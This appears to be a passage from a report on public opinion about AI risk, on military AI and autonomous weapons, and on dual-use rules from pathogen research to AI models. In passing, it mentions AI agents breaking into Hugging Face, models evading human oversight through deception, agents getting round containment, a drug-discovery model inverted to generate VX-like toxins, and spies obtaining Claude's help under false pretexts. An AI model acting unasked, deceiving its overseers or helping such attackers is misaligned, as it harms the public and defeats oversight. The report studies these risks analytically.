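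### Changes over time and differences between pollsters

Quinnipiac has tracked whether fears have grown by asking several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports 55% for March 2026, and in September the figure was 53%.

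Each of the two 2026 polls had a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the margin for a change between them is about $\sqrt{3.4^2 + 3.4^2} \approx 4.8$ points. If the 2025 poll was of similar size, the 11-point rise is too large to be chance. The later 2-point fall could easily be chance. On this question, opinion turned against AI before agents broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in produced no clear change. But the question is about daily life, and someone could be alarmed by the break-in without expecting it to affect their day.

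The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a survey, in February–March and June–July, with 1,241 people in both. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so there may have been no change. The survey could detect larger shifts, since opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by nearly 12 points. But the second wave ended on 19 July, before the details of the break-in were public.

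Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society. The share who said so rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. If the August poll was about as large as September's, the margin of error for the change is about 4 points, so this rise could also be chance, and random variation would make one month the highest even if opinion had stayed the same.

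Comparing results from different pollsters is much riskier. In March, for example, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. The table lists this result with those from three other 2026 polls.

| Poll | What it asked about | Negative | Positive | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Impact on the United States over ten years | 42% | 17% | 32% equal, 9% not sure |
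| YouGov, March | Effects on society | 47% | 16% | 27% equally positive and negative |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Impact on society now | 39% | 11% | The rest unsure or no answer |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% | 34% | 13% no opinion |

The two September polls ended a week apart, but their negative shares differ by 14 points. Comparing Annenberg's 42% with Quinnipiac's 53% would suggest that Americans were turning against AI, while comparing YouGov's 47% with the 39% from Reuters/Ipsos would suggest the opposite. Much of the difference probably comes from the answers on offer. Annenberg and YouGov had a middle option for people who expected equal amounts of good and bad, and Quinnipiac reported no such answer. When YouGov (2026) let people choose as many feelings about advances in AI as they liked, in a survey that ended on 2 April,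 54% called themselves cautious, 47% concerned and 38% skeptical.

None of the repeated questions separates misuse from autonomous AI, so they don't show whether the fear of agents grew in 2026. Question format alone could account for the difference between the 8% who wrote about autonomous AI in Civiqs's 2025 poll and the 33% who chose agents in Quinnipiac's. Few people think of any particular danger unprompted, as Civiqs respondents had to, whereas Quinnipiac's respondents chose between only two.

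### Outside the United States

Surveys in other countries have mostly asked broader questions. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the main ones. From 2020 to 2024, a German project periodically surveyed 1,000 people about topics such as where AI should be used and whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks about risks and benefits every two weeks. In one of its 2023 surveys, 28% of British adults saw more risks than benefits and 14% saw more benefits, but the largest group, 43%, thought them equal.

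The closest foreign comparison is the British survey by Cave and colleagues, in which more people were concerned about an AI uprising than about AI strengthening their own military. This looks like the reverse of the American ranking, but a stronger British military is a very different concern from criminals using chatbots, and the survey took place years before ChatGPT.

Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain, and they warn against applying results from one region to another. People in countries that worry less about AI overall might still rank the dangers of human misuse and AI acting alone as Americans do, but finding out would require surveying them.

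### What polls cannot show

Some people who answer a poll have barely thought about the subject, so one test of how firm opinions are is to ask the same people twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this with a question about AI's impact on the country and found a correlation of 0.64 between answers given about four months apart. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to each other, and 0 that the first answer was no guide to the second. People evidently have real opinions on this, but many gave a different answer the second time. The average hardly moved, so shifts toward pessimism and optimism must have roughly balanced. Annenberg did not ask about misuse or agents, and opinions about which to fear more may be less stable because most people have never had to choose between them.

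Firm opinions don't always lead to action either. Even if 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, they might not vote on that issue or write to their representatives. Dreksler and colleagues caution that an attitude may not affect people's daily or political behaviour, and surveys rarely measure whether it does. In a database of 189 opinion surveys from 2014 to 2023, they found that 88% of the questions were about what people know or believe. Only 4% were about emotions such as fear, and 7% were about behaviour. Even a poll about fear may therefore mostly measure what people believe is dangerous.

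It is also hard to know what respondents mean by AI. Dreksler and colleagues point out that AI "is not just one thing", and that surveys have used the word for chatbots, driverless cars, facial recognition and robots. When a pollster asks about AI, someone who uses ChatGPT every day may think of that, while someone who has never used it may think of a film. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 71% of people who used generative AI daily called it just another technology, compared with 35% of those who never used it. This may be because using AI reassures people, or because people who find it alarming avoid it.

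People also know less about AI than they think. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of 5,154 adults surveyed from 5 July to 1 August said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and got 48% right on average, about what random guessing would score. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but they got only 49% right. Some people who chose between misuse and "autonomous AI agents" in September were probably guessing what an agent was.

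Polls can't show whether a fear is well founded. The public's ranking may partly reflect what people hear about, since Allaham and colleagues found that American news articles about AI harm mentioned misuse more often than AI failures. Experts disagree about what the incidents of 2026 mean, even though they have the same evidence. A question about which danger "concerns" people more also combines how often something happens with how bad it could be. Someone who ranks misuse first because of scams in the news may be right that it is more common, but still not know which danger could do more damage.

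## Public opinion on AI in real weapons

Polls on whether AI will harm people leave respondents to imagine the harm. Questions about military AI are more concrete because they describe a weapon and often state whether a person or a machine decides to fire. A *lethal autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", which brings to mind films in which machines hunt people. Armies also use AI for more routine tasks, such as analyzing satellite images, and people who oppose autonomous weapons may not object to these uses.

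### Killer robots and the public conscience

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a ban on autonomous weapons, has used public opinion as a legal argument. The Martens Clause, a passage in the law of war, protects people in cases that no treaty covers, partly by appealing to the "dictates of public conscience". If the public finds these weapons abhorrent, using them might break this rule. The campaign commissioned surveys from the polling company Ipsos in 2018 and 2020 and cited them as evidence of public opinion. According to *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024), 55% of American and 59% of Japanese respondents in the 2020 survey opposed autonomous weapons, but 56% of Indian respondents supported them.

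Opposition also depends on the circumstances. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them to protect American troops. In a 2018 poll cited in a later study by Horowitz and others, support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were developing similar weapons.

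That later study, *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023), compared autonomous weapons with three other technologies, using surveys of 1,000 Americans in 2018 and 1,000 in 2020. On a scale from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive), autonomous weapons averaged 2.03 in 2020, while self-driving cars averaged 2.41, robotic surgery 2.37 and automated defence against cyberattacks 2.36. When the question specified a mission of high importance to national security, the average for weapons rose to 2.31, close to the averages for the other technologies but still below the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

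### What people take from films

Some of this opposition might come from fiction. Young and Carpenter's *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No* (2018) found that Americans who had watched more frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But people who already dislike such weapons may interpret the films differently or remember them better, so this doesn't show that the films changed anyone's mind.

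In December 2022 and January 2023, Bode and colleagues surveyed roughly 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States on four kinds of story about AI, adapted from Cave and Dihal's list of hopes and fears. In all four countries, stories about AI making weapons smarter and more capable were the best known and most influential. Stories about machines overthrowing their makers came second in influence everywhere except Japan. In Japan, 34% of respondents said that none of the four kinds had influenced them, compared with 9% in India.

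Many respondents said popular culture had influenced their views on regulating AI weapons, but few explained how. Among Indians, 57% said it had, as did 51% of Americans and 39% of French respondents, while 51% of Japanese respondents were unsure. When asked to explain their answer, 42% of Americans, 50% of Indians, 58% of French respondents and 76% of Japanese respondents wrote that they didn't know. Most of those who gave a substantive answer wanted regulation, but few connected this to a story. Bode and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion about the influence of popular culture. The experiments with crime metaphors also suggest that people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

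In their written answers, many respondents, especially Americans, worried that the wrong people would use AI weapons or that the weapons would malfunction. Bode and colleagues suggest that the Terminator may be less influential than researchers assume. Even when the subject is killer robots, many people think first of whoever is in charge of them. Similarly, in 2026, more Americans put misuse ahead of autonomous agents than the reverse.

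### Six military uses in nine countries

The broadest evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey of 9,000 internet users conducted between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses involved lethal force and three did not, and within each group the AI's role increased from supporting human decisions to acting on its own.

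The table shows the average ratings in the least supportive country, the most supportive country and the United States. The last column is the average of the nine national figures.

| Use | Lethal | United Kingdom | United States | China | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | No | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
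| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Yes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | Yes | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Finding and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

The autonomous weapon came last in every country. On average, it scored 0.4 points lower than AI that suggests attacks, a bigger gap than between any two of the other five uses. But it fell below 4, the scale's midpoint, only in the United Kingdom. Jungherr and colleagues describe public opinion as conditionally permissive, meaning people accept most military uses of AI but become uneasy when a machine kills without human supervision.

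Public opinion doesn't fit the "killer robot" frame well, because the frame presents the least accepted use of AI as typical. It also draws attention away from uses that are already part of war. American air strikes on Iran in 2026 reportedly relied on AI to select targets, and reports of civilian casualties followed. In the survey, respondents found AI that identifies targets for air strikes nearly as acceptable as AI that jams enemy communications.

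The averages probably overstate support, because people who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to rate none of the six uses. Of the 9,000 respondents, 1,097 rated none, and the share who chose "cannot assess" ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. The wording may also have made the weapon more acceptable, since respondents read about a "defense system" that destroyed "enemy units". Jungherr and colleagues expect more opposition to an offensive weapon.

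Answers to another question in the same survey seem to contradict these ratings. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Americans averaged 6.05 and Germans 6.17, yet they gave average ratings of 4.31 and 4.15 to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Some may have thought that a commander who switches on such a system is still in control of it. Others may believe in the principle but make an exception for defence, as Horowitz's finding about protecting troops suggests. Quoted separately, the two results could give opposite impressions of what the public wants.

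### Why people who saw more risk were more supportive

Jungherr and colleagues also examined which beliefs predicted support. Besides rating the six uses, respondents answered sets of questions about AI's benefits ($B$) and risks ($R$), their willingness to accept military force ($H$, for hawkishness), their confidence in the international order ($C$), their trust in China, Russia and the United States ($T$), and their opposition on principle to lethal autonomy ($O$). Each was scored from 1 to 7. The model estimated a person's average support for the six uses as

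$$\text{support} = \text{baseline} + 0.45B + 0.17H + 0.10R + 0.10C - 0.02T - 0.01O + \dots$$

The baseline varies by country, and the dots stand for age, education and gender. Suppose two people give identical answers except that one scores 3 on AI's benefits and the other scores 5. The model predicts that the second will rate military AI $2 \times 0.45 = 0.9$ points higher. The same difference in hawkishness would add only about 0.3 points, and opposition to lethal autonomy makes almost no difference to the average rating across all six uses.

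Support varied much more among people within each country than between countries. Only about 5% of the variation was between countries, and differences in the beliefs listed above, together with age, education and gender, accounted for nearly half of that 5%.

People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted in a statement published before they collected the data. A person who scored two points higher on risk was about 0.2 points more supportive, other things being equal. The effect is small, but chance is unlikely to explain it.

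They tentatively suggest that these people see military AI as a strategic necessity. Someone who thinks AI is powerful and dangerous may also expect rival states to use it, and so may not want their own country to go without it. This resembles Schelling's problem, in which fear of the other side becomes a reason to act first. They also suggest a simpler explanation: people who rate both the risks and the benefits highly may just think AI is important. Their survey can't show which explanation is right, because they questioned each person only once and didn't ask what respondents expected adversaries to do.

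Other results from the survey give only limited support to the first explanation, that fear of rivals makes people more supportive of military AI. If it did, people with less confidence in international rules should have been more supportive, but they were less so, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more did support military AI more, but each extra point of distrust went with only about 0.05 points more support. The questions about risk covered unemployment, manipulation of voters, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence, but not war, so a person worried mainly about jobs could have a high risk score.

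Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. Their high scores for benefits, risks, confidence in the international order and support for military AI would produce positive links between all of these. Jungherr and colleagues removed respondents who rushed through giving the same answer to everything, but milder cases are harder to detect. An experiment could test the strategic explanation by telling some respondents that a rival is building a particular weapon and telling others that no rival is. Horowitz's 2016 results suggest that the first group would be more supportive, but the experiment would also need to show that the effect was strongest among people who thought AI was dangerous.

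### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While Jungherr and colleagues were collecting their data, a public dispute arose in the United States over who sets limits on military AI. According to YouGov, the Pentagon wanted the military to be free to use AI tools for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to keep its tools from being used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

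There is a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a company. A supplier's restrictions could also leave soldiers without a tool they rely on during a war. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit if legislators haven't yet considered what AI makes possible. A company may also know better than its customer how often its model makes mistakes.

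By late February, the Pentagon was issuing threats and ultimatums to Anthropic. The polling company Morning Consult asked Americans about designating a company a supply chain risk, a label that can cost it military business, and about using emergency laws to force it to comply. The talks broke down without an agreement, and Jungherr and colleagues cite a 1 March *New York Times* account of how they fell apart. Three days later, *The Washington Post* reported that Anthropic's Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran, so the military was relying on the company's technology during the dispute.

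Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, questioned 1,976 American adults on 25 February. It found that 79% thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. While 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them, and 13% opposed even research.

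Respondents also tended to side with Anthropic on who should set limits, with 53% saying AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used and 29% saying companies should be required to give the military full access. In March, YouGov found a similar lead of 44% to 25% for letting companies restrict military use.

Republicans, however, answered the two polls very differently. In February, 43% of them thought companies should be allowed to set restrictions. In March, only 24% did, and 47% thought the military should be able to use AI tools however it wanted. They may have rallied behind a Republican administration as the dispute became better known. The wording may also have mattered. The February question gave domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples of what a company might ban, which may have made restrictions sound more reasonable. Two polls aren't enough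 to separate these explanations.

Many of these opinions were probably not firm. In February, 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. Among those aware of it, 50% called penalizing Anthropic government overreach and 35% called it necessary for national security. Thirty percent of respondents were unsure about supply chain designations. The agreement that a human should make the final decision seems firmer because it crosses party lines, but it didn't settle who should enforce that rule. A Republican could want a human to approve every strike and still think the Pentagon, not Anthropic, should decide whether to require it.

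### Whether the fear spreads

If fear of killer robots spread to other uses of AI, people who strongly opposed lethal autonomy should also have been less willing to let the military use AI to read satellite images. Jungherr and colleagues tested this by repeating their analysis for different groups of uses. The table shows how much support changed with each one-point increase in a belief, other things being equal.

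| Belief | Three non-lethal uses | Three lethal uses | Autonomous weapon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has benefits | +0.41 | +0.49 | +0.53 |
| AI has risks | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.15 |
| Military force is acceptable | +0.18 | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Lethal autonomy is wrong | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.13 |

Opposition to lethal autonomy lowered support for the autonomous weapon. It also lowered support for lethal uses as a group, which include that weapon, but by less. It did not lower support for non-lethal uses. By this measure, the fear is largely limited to machines that kill without human approval.

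General opinions of AI, however, were linked to support for every military use, including the autonomous weapon. The YouGov poll shows a similar link. Among Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, 52% thought companies should be able to restrict military use and 18% thought the military should be able to use AI tools however it wanted. Those who expected positive effects were divided, with 40% taking the first view and 45% the second.

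Jungherr and colleagues suggest that everyday experience with AI may therefore matter more than killer robots. But they measured what people thought of AI's benefits, not how much they used it. In earlier surveys by Horowitz and colleagues, people who were more familiar with AI were more supportive of self-driving cars, robotic surgery and automated cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons. So a good experience with a chatbot may improve someone's opinion of AI without making them more supportive of its use in weapons.

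Fear of AI weapons could also shape people's opinions of AI in general. Someone who learned to fear AI from reports of killer robots might come to see few benefits in any AI. Jungherr and colleagues' model would then attribute that person's low support to their opinion of AI's benefits, which would hide the effect of the fear. Their survey also covered only military uses, so it can't show whether fear of autonomous weapons makes people more wary of AI in hospitals or schools. Horowitz and colleagues' surveys did include civilian uses, and respondents supported those more than weapons, so people at least distinguish between the two.

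Specialists may connect the two more readily. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 people who work in national security. According to the foreword, most put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable, and the group wouldn't prioritize developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. They worry about autonomy whether or not the system is a weapon.

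The evidence suggests that the wider public mostly fears one use of AI in weapons, which is killing without human approval. Campaigners for a ban on killer robots can therefore expect sympathy when they describe machines that do this. They can't count on the same sympathy when they object to software that recommends targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer has only seconds to check each one.

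## Dual-use rules from pathogens to AI models

Most rules on armaments don't apply to general-purpose AI models, because companies don't build these models as weapons. Biologists have long had a similar problem, because an experiment that helps make a vaccine may also help someone start an epidemic. When governments began writing rules for AI, they borrowed the term "dual use" and several controls from biology and export law. Most of these controls are meant for harm done by a person, so they are less useful against an AI agent that does damage nobody asked for.

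### How review works in the life sciences

*Dual-use research of concern* is life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm, and which institutions review for that reason. The White House issued a policy on such research on 29 March 2012, as Holtcamp reported in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012). A project needed review only if it involved both one of 15 listed agents and toxins and one of seven listed kinds of experiment. For example, the policy covered making the plague bacterium resistant to antibiotics, but not doing the same to an unlisted bacterium. Lists like these are easy to apply, but they miss dangerous work on anything their writers left out.

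The policy appeared during a dispute over bird flu. The H5N1 strain had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but it did not spread between humans. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with US government funding, altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads among people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

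The groups sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. Eight members received the manuscripts by courier that October, with instructions to destroy them afterwards, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. In December the full board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, but it had no legal power to enforce this. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was also no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after scientists had submitted them.

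The board wanted researchers with a legitimate need to receive the full details privately, but US and Dutch rules on exporting sensitive information were among the obstacles, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's, CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reported. The board said that the revised papers did not seem to allow immediate misuse and that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for them in nature, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The two journals published the papers that spring and summer.

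Publication was a late point at which to intervene. By the time the board saw the manuscripts, both groups had made their viruses, and Fouchier had described his at a conference in Malta. Leaving out the methods might have kept them from a terrorist, but it would not have made the viruses in the two laboratories less likely to escape. The board did worry that others might repeat the experiments carelessly, though *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes this concern as secondary, at least at first. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that in January 2012 flu researchers agreed to suspend the laboratory work itself for 60 days. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the pause, begun by a group of 40, lasted a year.

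A 2024 US policy expanded the list of agents and added a category for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The day before it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace the policy and suspended federal funding for some of the riskiest experiments. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff had judged the 2024 policy, describe it as "quickly rescinded".

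The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. Reviewers now ask whether research could produce any of seven outcomes, instead of starting from a list of agents. These outcomes include making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it infects, and reviving an extinct agent. The government will not fund work that aims at such an outcome or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it, if the result could seriously harm society. Work that merely could produce such an outcome may go ahead after the review shown in the table.

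| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before applying for money | The lead scientist states in writing whether the project could produce one of the outcomes, and an official at her institution certifies the application. |
| If it could | She and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh the risks against the benefits. |
| Before funding | They write a full assessment and a plan to keep the project from turning into prohibited research. An independent federal board reviews these, within 90 days if practicable. |
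| During the work | The committee checks the plan at least once a year. If the work may have become prohibited research, the scientist stops immediately and reports it within 24 hours. |
| Publication | She follows any conditions on sharing information, and journals decide whether to give the manuscript extra review. |

The plan might change the experiment, for instance by substituting a harmless relative of the virus, or it might restrict who can enter the laboratory. The federal board may randomly audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not dangerous. Even at that rate, a false statement would have a three in four chance of not being audited, so the system relies heavily on fear of the penalty, which can be a loss of federal funding for life-science research for up to five years.

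ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the government's preparedness agency, calls the policy "a single, clear standard." But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion. Their concern is reasonable, because the policy bans a project when an outcome is a "substantial risk" and requires review when it is only a possibility, but attaches no number to either. Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and thinks it would prohibit experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

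As of late 2026, the policy is only partly in effect. Funding agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review bodies are in place. Private research is mostly outside the rules because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no single federal law covers laboratory safety and security.

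The policy also defines two terms that are useful for thinking about AI. *Biosafety* means preventing accidental exposure or release, and *biosecurity* means preventing theft, misuse and deliberate release. An air filter mainly serves biosafety, while a locked freezer mainly serves biosecurity. AI developers need something like both, but an AI agent, unlike a pathogen, can look for a way around the measures meant to contain it.

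### A drug-discovery program run in reverse

Before a 2021 conference on chemical and biological weapons, the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory asked a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company had never considered the question, because it had spent decades trying to keep its molecules from being toxic. Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces part of the 2022 paper he wrote about the episode with Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi.

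Its program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them using predictions of what they would do in the body. A molecule normally gains points for acting on the cause of a disease and loses points for being toxic. If $a$ is the predicted activity and $t$ the predicted toxicity, the change was, in simplified form,

$$\text{score} = a - t \quad\longrightarrow\quad \text{score} = a + t$$

In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, although nobody had entered its exact structure, and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic. The work required only some programming, open-source data and a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The team did not narrow down the results or make any of the molecules.

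The exercise showed how easily someone could redirect such a program, but not that the molecules were as toxic as predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, draws this distinction. Someone who wanted a weapon would still have to find out which predictions were right, get the ingredients, make the substance without dying, keep it stable and spread it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly proved impossible in practice.

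Suppose, for illustration, that one prediction in ten is right, that a chemist could make one in ten of those molecules, and that one in ten of those would work as a weapon. That leaves 40 of the 40,000. The number isn't reassuring, but the program doesn't show which 40 they are, and finding out would take a well-equipped laboratory and a lot of time. A group with those resources could make a known agent instead. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022), written from inside the Spiez Laboratory, makes this argument and notes that partly published methods for traditional agents are easier to use than new ones. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) more bluntly calls the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", since the world already has enough of them.

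Inspectors might still struggle with new molecules. Brackmann and colleagues explain that the Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical used as a weapon, so a new one would be just as illegal as VX. But the treaty's verification measures rely on lists of specific chemicals, which would not include the new one. The lists in the 2012 biology policy had a similar gap.

In biology, too, information is only one of several obstacles. A 2025 laboratory study tested whether chatbots helped novices with practical work. A later analysis of the transcripts, summarized in Homeland Security Newswire's news digest *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, found that the chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice. The analysis suggests that bad advice held the novices back, as well as a lack of hands-on skill. Better models might improve the advice without giving novices that skill.

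The Spiez Laboratory approved the drug-discovery paper before the team submitted it, and the editor and reviewers then cut details that the team's own censorship had left in. After five months, the journal released it by accident before telling the team, according to Ekins, who still asks whether publishing was right. The approval and the cuts were not compulsory, and the 2026 biology policy would not have made them so, even though public grants had helped pay for the company's software. The policy covers biological agents and does not prohibit purely computational work unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved.

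The same reversal can happen by mistake. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a version of the language model GPT-2 to write text that people rated highly, when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible, most of it sexually explicit. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. No check on MegaSyn's customers or GPT-2's users would have prevented this, because only the developers were involved, and they meant no harm.

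### How AI rules took up the idea

OpenAI had already applied dual-use thinking to language models that February, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy. The delay gave researchers some time to study the smaller versions, but withholding the full model could work only until somebody else reproduced it.

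Governments later used the term too. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a *dual-use foundation model* roughly as a large general-purpose model that is very good, or could easily be modified to become very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

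The last example may not be a use at all, because a model that deceives its operators may not be serving any user, unlike one that helps a terrorist make a weapon. The word "permitting" also doesn't specify who evades control, so the example could cover both an employee who hides what he is doing with a model and a model that hides what it is doing from everyone. Including it under "dual use" had the advantage that the same duties applied to every example. Companies that trained models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's files and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. These duties began before release, when a developer's own tests might cause harm. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his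 first day back in office.

The guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, wrote under the order was narrower than the order. Its drafts of July 2024 and January 2025, titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect it from theft, measure the risk of misuse, reduce that risk before release and watch for misuse afterwards. A developer could follow this advice well and still leave a test server open to its own AI agents. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises the government's AI testing centre to start from the worst biological outcomes, identify which abilities would lead to them and design tests for those abilities. The 2026 pathogen policy also starts from outcomes, but neither document deals with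 what a model does unasked.

The European Union treated misuse and loss of control as separate risks. Companies can follow its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to assessing four risks from the most capable models. Three mainly concern misuse by people: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, and because it is listed separately, a company can't deal with it by pointing to its rules for customers. Signatories also commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

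The 2026 pathogen policy doesn't restrict most AI work. It applies if a scientist plans to make a dangerous agent designed with a computer's help, but it doesn't prohibit the design itself. The White House will instead set up a group to monitor developments in AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Just before the policy came out, *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) proposed going further by requiring a review before anyone trains a biological AI model that is likely to have a dangerous ability or that will learn from sensitive data on pathogens. The paper cites a survey of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse.

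AI companies have tested restricted access mainly in cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations so they could find and repair flaws in important software. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk under its own safety rules, but restricted only advanced cyber uses. The public version refuses such requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Both approaches involve checking who the user is, which should help against spies like those of GTG-1002, who got Claude's help by claiming to work for security firms.

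### What each control does about each danger

The table compares five common controls by what they do about people who misuse AI and about AI systems that act without authorization.

| Control | People who would misuse AI | Systems acting without authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Keep a model from unvetted users until someone steals it or builds an equivalent | Reduce harm among customers, but not during the developer's own tests |
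| Limits on publication | Keep methods or model files from attackers | Little effect, though secrecy about how a test is scored may make cheating harder |
| Export controls | Slow down foreign governments and firms | None at home, and they may delay warnings to people abroad |
| Tests before release | Measure how much a model would help an attacker | Measure what it does unasked, but a badly contained test can itself do harm |
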